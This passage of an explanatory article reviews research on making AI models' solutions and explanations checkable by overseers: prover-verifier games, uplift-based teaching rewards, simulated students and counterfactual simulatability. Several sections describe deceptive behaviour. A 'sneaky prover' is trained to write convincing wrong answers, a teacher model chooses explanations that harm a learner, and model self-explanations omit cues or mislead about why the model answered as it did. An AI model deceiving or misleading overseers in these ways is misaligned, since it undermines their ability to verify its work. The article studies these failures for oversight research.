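The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, and kept the results of 71 who did better than chance. The contractors had at most 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly 16,000 judgments, and each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

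The contractors could reliably judge the original model's solutions. They became slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, especially on problems that prover could not reliably solve. They became faster and more accurate from round to round with the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems.

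This is good evidence that training against a small model can make solutions easier for people to check. However, these were school problems that the contractors could probably have solved with more time, so the result is more relevant to an overseer who lacks time than to one who lacks expertise.

The main study also included no solutions from the sneaky prover. Its incorrect solutions came from provers that were not trained to deceive, so it measured how well people caught ordinary mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot study, in which contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. The flaws became subtler. One late solution divided 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so gave an answer of four gallons instead of three.

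Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may have been flawed. Its ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy, but fatigue could have lowered it even if later solutions were no harder to judge. The pilot is the only human evidence that rewarding convincingness alone, as in approval training, did not make solutions easier to judge. A new study would need to show contractors the rounds in random order.

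### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The name follows Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which uses "performance tax" for how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned one. Leike argues that such taxes discourage companies from adopting safer methods.

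The helpful prover gets 40% of problems wrong, compared with 20% for the less legible prover. Because it makes twice as many errors, its legibility reduces the number of errors an overseer accepts only if it cuts the share they miss by more than half. For example, an overseer who misses 50% of the less legible prover's errors would have to miss fewer than 25% of the helpful prover's to accept fewer errors overall.

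Other research suggests that some loss is common but not inevitable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Much weaker models were shown parts of this reasoning, and the study measured how often they then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a modest correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first.

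Nobody had trained these models to be legible, so the correlation may reflect what developers reward. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for clearer reasoning. They removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. When they trained a small model only for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. When they added a reward for sufficiency, it rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency also rose on a stricter test that removed any restatement of the question from the reasoning.

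Sufficiency is much easier to achieve than checkability, though, because clear reasoning to a wrong answer also passes the test. Yu and colleagues did not train any model to write convincing errors, and they used a strong model to read the reasoning. Their result shows that a model can write more informative reasoning without losing accuracy, but it does not show that a weak reader could reject the model's wrong solutions.

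### Having a second model write up the solution

Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, and the rough work that helps a model find an answer may not explain it well. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn its work into a readable solution, and Kim and Lee have tried a version of this.

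In Kim and Lee's "decoupled" game, they first train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work. It earns rewards for convincing solutions, which must end with the solver's answer in its faithful role and with a wrong answer in its sneaky role. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem, in which the translator at equilibrium is checkable and faithful to the solver.

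Tests of the method on school mathematics used Llama-2-7b, a fairly old and weak model, as the solver and translator, and a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's answers matched the solver's on 99.8% of test problems, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This is to be expected, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. Faithfulness here means only that the two answers match. The translator may give different reasons from the solver's, and its text need not reflect what caused the solver to choose the answer.

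The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably overstates the advantage of the new method. Kim and Lee used different models from Kirchner and colleagues and changed several parts of the training, partly to speed it up. They stopped the ordinary game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of its loss.

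It is less clear whether the translator's solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the solutions became shorter and better organised, but in one of their examples the translator made the solution harder to check by leaving out a step that the solver had included. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader can tell which is right only by noticing that the problem is to find the total and doing the missing addition.

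The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and the faithful translator then had to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both roles are trying to trick the verifier in such cases. Their reward penalises convincing versions of wrong answers, but it penalises unconvincing ones more. A solution with a below-average score receives −2, while one with an above-average score receives −V′, which is always a smaller penalty because V′ cannot exceed about 1.7 with the four attempts per problem they used. If a solver blamed the double charges on a database collision, this reward would still favour a persuasive note about the collision, and only the verifier's training would work against that.

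### Whether checking is enough

Some researchers think overseers need only be able to check a model's work. Kirchner and colleagues write that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof that no person understands.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

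Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing just the AI's answer and its confidence also worked. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced their decisions.

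They also limit their claim to single decisions and accept that explanations can have other uses, such as helping people judge whether a model will do well on new cases. Verification is also hard in many tasks. Even in the maze, where a valid path proves that there is a way through, an invalid path does not prove that there is none.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks is enough to accept a claim. Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and c the chance that they carry it out properly. Let a be the chance that the model supplies what the check requires when the claim is true. After n similar checks,

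chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c × (1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ.

If q is 0.5 and both a and c are 0.99, five checks let through at most 3.3% of false claims and accept at least 90% of true ones. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones by accident. The person doesn't need access to the model's internals or to understand the whole argument.

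The value of q is hard to know because it must hold however cleverly the model answers, so it has to come from the structure of the task. Suppose a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, and an organiser checks one requirement at random each time. Then q is 0.98, and even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 149 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. Checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker. For the shop's repair, nobody knows what share of possible faults the delayed-reply test would reveal.

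Checking can also fail completely when the verifier knows too little. Zhang and colleagues had models question each other about difficult problems, but without following the formal procedure. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was correct. On the same exam, a stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 37% of another model's wrong answers and 74% of its right ones.

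Roytburg and colleagues found a similar limit. In mathematics, weak models detected errors better when the reasoning came from models that had scored well for usefulness. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once the researchers took the length of the reasoning into account. A weak reader can redo arithmetic from the page, but can't confirm a fact about chemistry without already knowing it or looking it up.

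Relying on checks is reasonable where reliable ones exist, and an overseer with thirty changes to approve may have no alternative. But checkability concerns only the solution being read. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well contractors judged the solutions they were reading, and limited each person to four hours of work to keep learning from affecting the results. They did not include a transfer test, so their experiment can't show whether anyone became better at judging new problems without help.

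This matters because an overseer also has to decide what to check. The delayed-reply test, for example, won't prompt a reviewer to ask about crashes. If the model chooses which claims to make checkable, a reviewer who checks only those claims will miss any problem the model leaves out.

The training also requires problems with known answers, but overseers most need help with problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on a wide range of problems with known answers will also write legible solutions to other problems, but they used only one set of school problems and did not test this.

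In software, developers could use automated tests in place of known answers, but tests miss some faults. A fix that passed every test but failed after a crash would count as correct in training, and the verifier would learn to accept similar fixes.

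## Rewarding explanations by what a learner can do afterwards

Training against a verifier does not show whether a reader could judge the next case. Developers could reward that ability more directly by having the proxy reader learn from the explanations and then testing it on new problems. Most research on this idea concerns explanations of a task.

### Uplift as a reward

The reward that comes closest to the goal is

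reward = learner's score on new cases after reading − its score on the same cases without the explanation.

The reward is the learner's uplift on a transfer test, calculated for every explanation the model writes during training. The learner is also a model, so researchers can restart it from a saved copy and score the same learner with and without the explanation. For oversight, the test's new cases should be claims for the learner to judge, with enough wrong ones that agreeing more readily doesn't raise the learner's score.

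Testing a learner without the explanation is harder when the learner is a language model. A human reviewer remembers some of an explanation after handing it back, but a model retains only what is in its parameters and its prompt, the text it works from. Deleting the explanation from the prompt therefore erases what the model gained from it. Researchers can instead leave the explanation in the prompt while the learner works on different problems, train the learner's parameters on it, or let the learner keep its own notes.

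### Explanations that give away the answer

Testing the learner on the explained case takes less work, because nobody has to write new cases, but it can reward the wrong explanation. Suppose a small model has to choose the right repair for the shop's program from five options. Without help, it chooses correctly 20% of the time and repairs 3 of 10 other programs. Explanation A gives the right repair, which is to move the line that creates the identifier. Explanation B gives the rule that a retry must carry the same identifier as the attempt it repeats, and the learner has to work out which option follows that rule.

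| | Explained case | Uplift | New cases | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| A: states the answer | 99% | +79 points | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| B: teaches the rule | 80% | +60 points | 7 of 10 | +40 points |

A reward based on the explained case favours A, and one based on new cases favours B. Combining the two helps only if the new cases have enough weight. In this example, A still earns more if the explained case makes up more than about 68% of the reward.

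Researchers call this problem answer leakage. It is hard to avoid when the learner is tested on the same case that was explained, because a full explanation of why an answer is right normally contains the answer.

### Early experiments with model learners

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) dealt with leakage by withholding explanations during the test. The explanations highlighted the words that had led a model to judge a film review positive or negative. Other models learned to predict that model's verdicts, some with the highlights and some without, and all were then tested on new reviews without highlights. The paper measured the value of the explanations as the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

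To test the method, Pruthi and colleagues created a worthless explanation that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A learner that could see these highlights during the test could infer every verdict from their position. In one comparison without highlights at test time, learners trained on these highlights predicted 82.8% of verdicts correctly, while learners that had never seen any highlights predicted 91.5%. Training on highlights based on the model's attention, which governs how much it draws on each word, raised accuracy to 93.9%.

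In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), a model with 65 billion parameters explained ten questions, two at a time, to one with seven billion. With the explanations kept in its prompt, the smaller model's accuracy on other questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. Adding examples without explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations accounted for only part of the gain.

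Saha and colleagues also tested the learner on the same questions that had been explained. For school arithmetic, they showed it only the first step of each explanation, since the full explanation would have contained the answer.

### Reinforcement Learning Teachers

In both of these experiments, researchers used a learner to evaluate explanations but did not train the teacher on the results. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained theirs this way in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, aiming to produce training data for models. Developers often train a small model on a large one's written reasoning, but Cetin and colleagues suspected that a model trained to solve problems would not necessarily explain them well. Such a model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves. They therefore gave the teacher the solution and trained it only to explain.

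The training works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a mathematics or programming problem with its solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other.
2. The learner, a model with seven billion parameters, reads the problem and the explanation. The researchers record how probable it then finds each token of the solution.
3. They also record how plausible the learner finds each token of the explanation, given only the problem and the explanation up to that point.
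4. They combine these measurements into a reward and adjust the teacher to make high-scoring explanations more probable.

Let p be the probability the learner gives to a token of the solution. For each position in the explanation, let T(w) be the probability that the teacher, which has seen the solution, gives to a possible next token w, and L(w) the probability that the learner gives it. The gap between them, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

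D = sum over all w of T(w) × log(T(w) / L(w)).

D is zero if the learner expects exactly what the teacher expects, and it grows when the teacher favours tokens the learner finds unlikely. Then

solution score = average log p + 0.01 × lowest log p

plausibility penalty = average D + 0.01 × highest D

reward = solution score − 3 × plausibility penalty.

The solution score alone would favour explanation A. If we treat the repair as a single token and ignore the small lowest and highest terms, A's solution score is log 0.99, or −0.01, and B's is log 0.80, or −0.22. But A states the repair before giving any reason for it, which a learner that has seen only the faulty program would not expect. Suppose the penalty is 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. Then A's reward is −0.01 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.91, B's is −0.22 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.52, and training favours B.

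Cetin and colleagues confirmed that the penalty was necessary by training a teacher without it. That teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. They then trained fresh copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on explanations from different teachers and tested them on three sets of hard problems.

| What the learner studied | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH 500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average |
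|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Explanations from the full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Explanations without the plausibility penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Explanations without the lowest and highest terms | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |

The teacher trained without the penalty left learners worse off than if they had studied nothing. With the full reward, the seven-billion-parameter teacher produced slightly better results than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there is a single problem, and the overall difference could be chance. But the new explanations also did better when Cetin and colleagues used a larger learner, and when they used only 1,000 explanations instead of about 17,000.

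This final test measures transfer to new problems, but the reward comes entirely from the explained problem, so the plausibility penalty has to make up for the lack of new problems in the reward. Cetin and colleagues checked how well it does this. Before reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by reward, then trained one learner on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between rank and the learner's performance on new problems was over 0.89.

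The reward has disadvantages for training models to explain things to overseers. It measures whether a step is plausible to the learner, not whether it is true, so a false step gets no extra penalty if the learner would have believed it anyway. It also discourages steps that introduce new information. A learner that doesn't know that the payment company ignores repeated identifiers will find that fact surprising, so the reward penalizes stating it, even though the explanation depends on it. The teacher's explanations were also 39% longer on average than DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which matters far more for a reviewer with thirty changes to approve than for a model.

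### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

A weaker model can also be asked to finish a stronger one's reasoning, as Roytburg and colleagues did in their study of 12 models. They cut off each piece of reasoning at various points, up to its full length, and gave the fragments to models with one billion and 3.8 billion parameters. They call the weak models' average accuracy across those points transfer utility. The weak model works on the same problem as the stronger one, so this measure does not test transfer to new problems.

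Leakage is a danger here too, since reasoning that states the answer in its first line would score highly at almost every point. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure. Divide the reasoning into n equal parts, and let hᵢ be the share of cases in which the weak model first succeeds after part i. Then

evenness = −(sum of hᵢ × log hᵢ) / log n.

Evenness is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point, and 1 if its first successes are spread equally over the reasoning. The researchers also recalculated transfer utility using only fragments that ended before the correct answer appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed much the same (average correlation 0.84), so leaked answers do not explain most of the differences between them.

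On problems that all 12 models had solved, they then compared transfer utility with the scores from two reward models and found a correlation close to zero. Training on scores like these would therefore do little to make a model write reasoning that a weaker one could use.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter model solves a mathematics problem, and the researchers keep a random portion of its reasoning, between 30% and 90%. A 3-billion-parameter model continues from there. The larger model earns 1 point if the smaller one reaches the right answer, and only 0.1 for reaching it itself.

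On MATH 500, this training produced 77.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for training on correct answers alone. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised these scores to 84.2% and 82.2%, respectively. The smaller model also became better at finishing the larger one's reasoning. With training on correct answers alone, the smaller model's ability to do this declined late in training, even though the larger model's accuracy held steady.

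The benefit depended on the models. When Lee and colleagues replaced the smaller model with one from a different developer, the larger model's accuracy was 74.0%, lower than without the reward. When they trained a Llama model in place of the larger one, its accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for training on correct answers alone, though its most common answer was right more often. The reward also doesn't stop a model from stating its answer early, so a weaker model may be able to finish a solution because it understood it or because only the easy part was left.

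### Tutors trained on simulated students

Training a tutor requires a learner that talks, because a tutor can respond to what a student says. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes two basic ways to make such a learner. Researchers can instruct a language model to play a student, perhaps with a description of a particular person, or train it on messages that real students wrote.

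In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a tutor discusses a problem with a simulated student, which then attempts the same problem several times. The reward is the share of attempts that succeed, minus a penalty λ if any of several judge models rejects the teaching. The developer has to choose a λ between zero, where the tutor would probably give away many answers, and a value so large that only the judges' approval matters. Any value above zero brings back some of the weaknesses of approval training.

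*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) proposes changing the test instead. The reward is how much better the student does after the conversation than before it. The test problem is a variant that the tutor did not discuss, and the student can see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. Telling the student the answer therefore earns the tutor almost no reward, and even a good explanation helps only if the student has put some of it into its own words. Two further rules require the tutor to be factually correct and not to hand over the solution. Because giving answers away earns so little reward, the developer does not have to balance these rules against the learning gain, and the same settings work for models of different sizes.

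This reward is the closest of these to the ideal, but it compares the student with itself before the conversation rather than with a student who had no tutor. It therefore rewards the tutor even when the student would have worked out the method alone while writing its messages. The rule against giving solutions may also be too strict for beginners, who often learn more from a worked example than from attempting the problem.

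*AdaTutor* (2026) uses a simulated student with an explicit list of the skills it lacks or has misunderstood. In one test, the student received help with one problem, and the researchers then removed that problem and the whole conversation. On 300 new problems that needed the same skills, the student's accuracy was 5.0% before any help and 67.7% after relevant feedback. It stayed at 5.0% when the feedback was irrelevant or addressed the wrong difficulty, and when the tutor only revealed the answer.

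The identical scores follow from the design. During the test, the student's prompt contains only the new problem and its list of skills. Revealing the answer doesn't change that list, so a tutor gains nothing by doing it. The experiment shows that the simulation follows its own rules for what counts as learning, but it doesn't show that those rules describe real students.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated students from the records of real ones and used them to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's mistake, a simulated student chooses again in the same position, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better a chess program rates the new move. Competitive players then rated the comments of three tutors: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one trained with the new simulated student.

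| Tutor | Comments without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| New simulated student | 90.5% | 3.31 |

The result is promising, but the better student may not have caused the improvement in accuracy, because the tutor in the last row was also penalized for describing the board wrongly and the one trained with GPT-5.4 was not. The penalty was useful because a reward based only on the student's success would reinforce a false description whenever the student still found a good move. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone's chess improved, since the raters judged the comments themselves.

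### Differences between model learners and people

Asking a model to play a particular person does not reliably make it behave like that person. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 predicted only 23% of a player's next moves when given that player's history. Their own simulated players, trained on real games, matched 51.5%. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, gave models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to reason about a new topic as that researcher would. For one model, Llama 3.1, the papers raised none of five measures of resemblance by more than 0.12 on a five-point scale. This is only indirect evidence about learners, because another model assigned the scores and imitating a researcher differs from imitating a pupil.

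It is even harder to simulate how a person responds to an explanation. The simulated chess players switched to the recommended move 91% of the time after reading guidance. But Yang and colleagues had no records of real players responding to that guidance, which a language model had written. Their training data assumed that the player would then find the best move. Training with a simulated learner that takes advice so readily may reward explanations that would leave a person confused. It may also reward false explanations, since the learner was never trained to reject them.

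Some explanations are useful only to machines. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would let another model imitate it perfectly, but no person could learn anything from it. They therefore allowed only explanations that people could read, and used several kinds of learner. The rankings of explanation methods agreed moderately well across learners, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

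A test with people did not confirm the ranking. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 film reviews with highlighted words and then predicted the model's verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen highlights based on attention, the best method for model learners, were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had seen randomly chosen words highlighted. With about ten people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, together with the trial by Ai and colleagues, in which high ratings from models did not lead to better learning by people, this result is a reason to test explanations on people as well.

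People can provide such evidence, but slowly. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in British classrooms, students who had trouble with a question received either a fixed hint or help in conversation. Those given a fixed hint succeeded on the next unit 53.3% of the time. Conversation with Google's tutoring model LearnLM raised this rate by about 10 percentage points (plausible range 4.6 to 15.4). A trial would need roughly 370 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

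Training requires far more tests. Cetin and colleagues scored about 128,000 explanations to train one teacher. If one person per explanation spent ten minutes reading it and being tested, that would take more than 20,000 hours, and each score would be very noisy. It would be more practical to use people to check the proxy reward. Researchers could repeat the ranking experiment with human readers, giving one group explanations that the reward ranks high and another group explanations that it ranks low. If the first group did not do better on new cases, the reward would be unsuitable for training, however much it helped model learners.

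### When the test repeats the teacher's mistake

Testing on new cases does not help if the answer key is wrong in the same way as the explanation. Suppose a model wrongly attributes most double charges to database collisions. It writes a note with this explanation, along with ten test cases and an answer key. The key is right for four cases and wrong for the other six, where the fault is in the identifiers.

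| | Score according to the model's key | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without the note | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Learner who has read the note | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The measured uplift is 70 percentage points, but the learner has actually become 10 points worse. The false note would earn a very high reward, and training would make the model better at teaching the false rule.

The teacher should therefore not choose the test. Selecting cases can do harm on its own. Saha and colleagues showed this by having a teacher explain the questions where its help was likely to hurt the learner most. Once it had explained 60% of them, the learner did no better than chance.

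The answer key is safer if it doesn't depend on the model's opinion. For the shop's program, developers could run the delayed-reply test on each proposed repair. Yang and colleagues used the chess program for this purpose. The cases should also include some where a tempting false rule and the true one give different answers, such as a double charge when the database has no second order for the first to collide with. A key written by a different model offers less protection, since Zhou found that models from different developers accept many of the same wrong answers. If nobody can check the answer to a question, a rise in the learner's score may mean only that the learner has come to agree with the teacher.

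## Explanations that let a reader predict the model's behaviour

An explanation of a model's own behaviour is in one way easier to test than an explanation of a task, because researchers can run the model on a new case and see what it does. Suppose a model reports that it found the fault in the shop's program by tracing the duplicate requests through the logs. Researchers can delete the logs, run the model thirty more times, and count how often it makes the same repair. If it nearly always does, the repair depended little on the logs.

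Faithfulness is harder to establish because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Many researchers therefore test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual is a changed version of the original input. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

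The test has three steps:

1. Language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation.
2. Readers work out which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They may use common knowledge, such as that penguins are birds. They set aside questions for which the explanation implies no answer.
3. The researchers put the remaining questions to the original model and compare its answers with the readers' predictions.

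Two measures summarise the result:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the predicted answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions.

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those six answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. An explanation about all birds has higher generality than one about eagles because it implies answers to more varied questions. Questions are more varied when they are less similar, and one way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain in total, leaving out common words such as "can".

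Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Precision was between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one case GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco rarely eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

People also rated how correct and coherent the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38, so careless rating can't account for this. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations any better at showing how it behaves.

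Precision has no control group, however. A reader who had seen only the model's answer might have predicted the other answers just as well.

### Predictions with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared predictions made with and without an explanation. First, 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

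Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. No one saw the questions a second time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing them again.

The volunteers' notes give some idea of why. Explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, and did harm when a believable detail distracted volunteers from what mattered. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

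Explanations seemed far more useful when Hong and Roth replaced the volunteers with models. They raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come only from guessing more often. On cases that people had also judged, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor proxy for a human reader.

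In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation, with a model, GPT-5-mini, as the only reader. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. To find the most influential parts of a passage, the researchers altered it and watched how the answer changed.

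| What GPT-5-mini read | Gain in exact predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed form of words | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

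Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the rewriting model had to fit the evidence into one short sentence.

Much of the gain from a model's reasoning carried over to predictions about other models. Reasoning by Llama, one of the three, raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two by an average of 18.2. So about three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage, which would help anyone predict a model that usually reads passages correctly. An explanation of the task can therefore be mistaken for an explanation of the model.

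The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, from short lists of facts. The changed cases were real records that differed in one or two facts. Five other models then predicted each model's judgments with and without its explanation. Because readers who already predict well have little room to improve, the researchers measured

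normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If readers predict a model's behaviour correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped readers more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This suggests that models can report something about themselves that an outside observer can't work out.

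Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Simulators that ignore the explanation

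A simulator, a proxy reader that predicts another model's outputs, may do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied simulators predicting how a small model would classify texts, for example by the profession of the person in a biography. The small model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

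On several sets of texts, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the small model's errors, presumably because they found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one group of biographies, one explanation listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as signs that the person was a dentist, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as signs that the person was not. Simulators had the same average score with either explanation.

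Researchers can try to force simulators to use the explanations by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 0". But the best explanation then just gave the hidden name, for example by linking Class 0 with "surgeon", which is another form of answer leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every comparison and testing mostly on cases that the model gets wrong.

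### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a simulator's predictions to train models. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Overseers often read it to find out why the model gave an answer, but models frequently leave out things that influenced the answer.

Most of the experiments planted a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Every question had two possible answers. The cues used in training changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The method has five steps:

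1. **Make pairs of inputs.** The original input contains the cue, and the counterfactual is the same question without it.
2. **Run the model on both.** This shows whether the cue changed its answer.
3. **Score the reasoning.** A simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts what the model answers without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
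4. **Rewrite unfaithful reasoning.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. **Train the model.** Training reduces a number called the loss. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the faithful reasoning and the answer that went with it. It also falls, with less weight, as the model becomes less likely to write the unfaithful reasoning. Examples count for more if reading the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

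Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds. Hase and Potts also train the model on some of its own answers to the counterfactual questions, so that those answers stay much the same.

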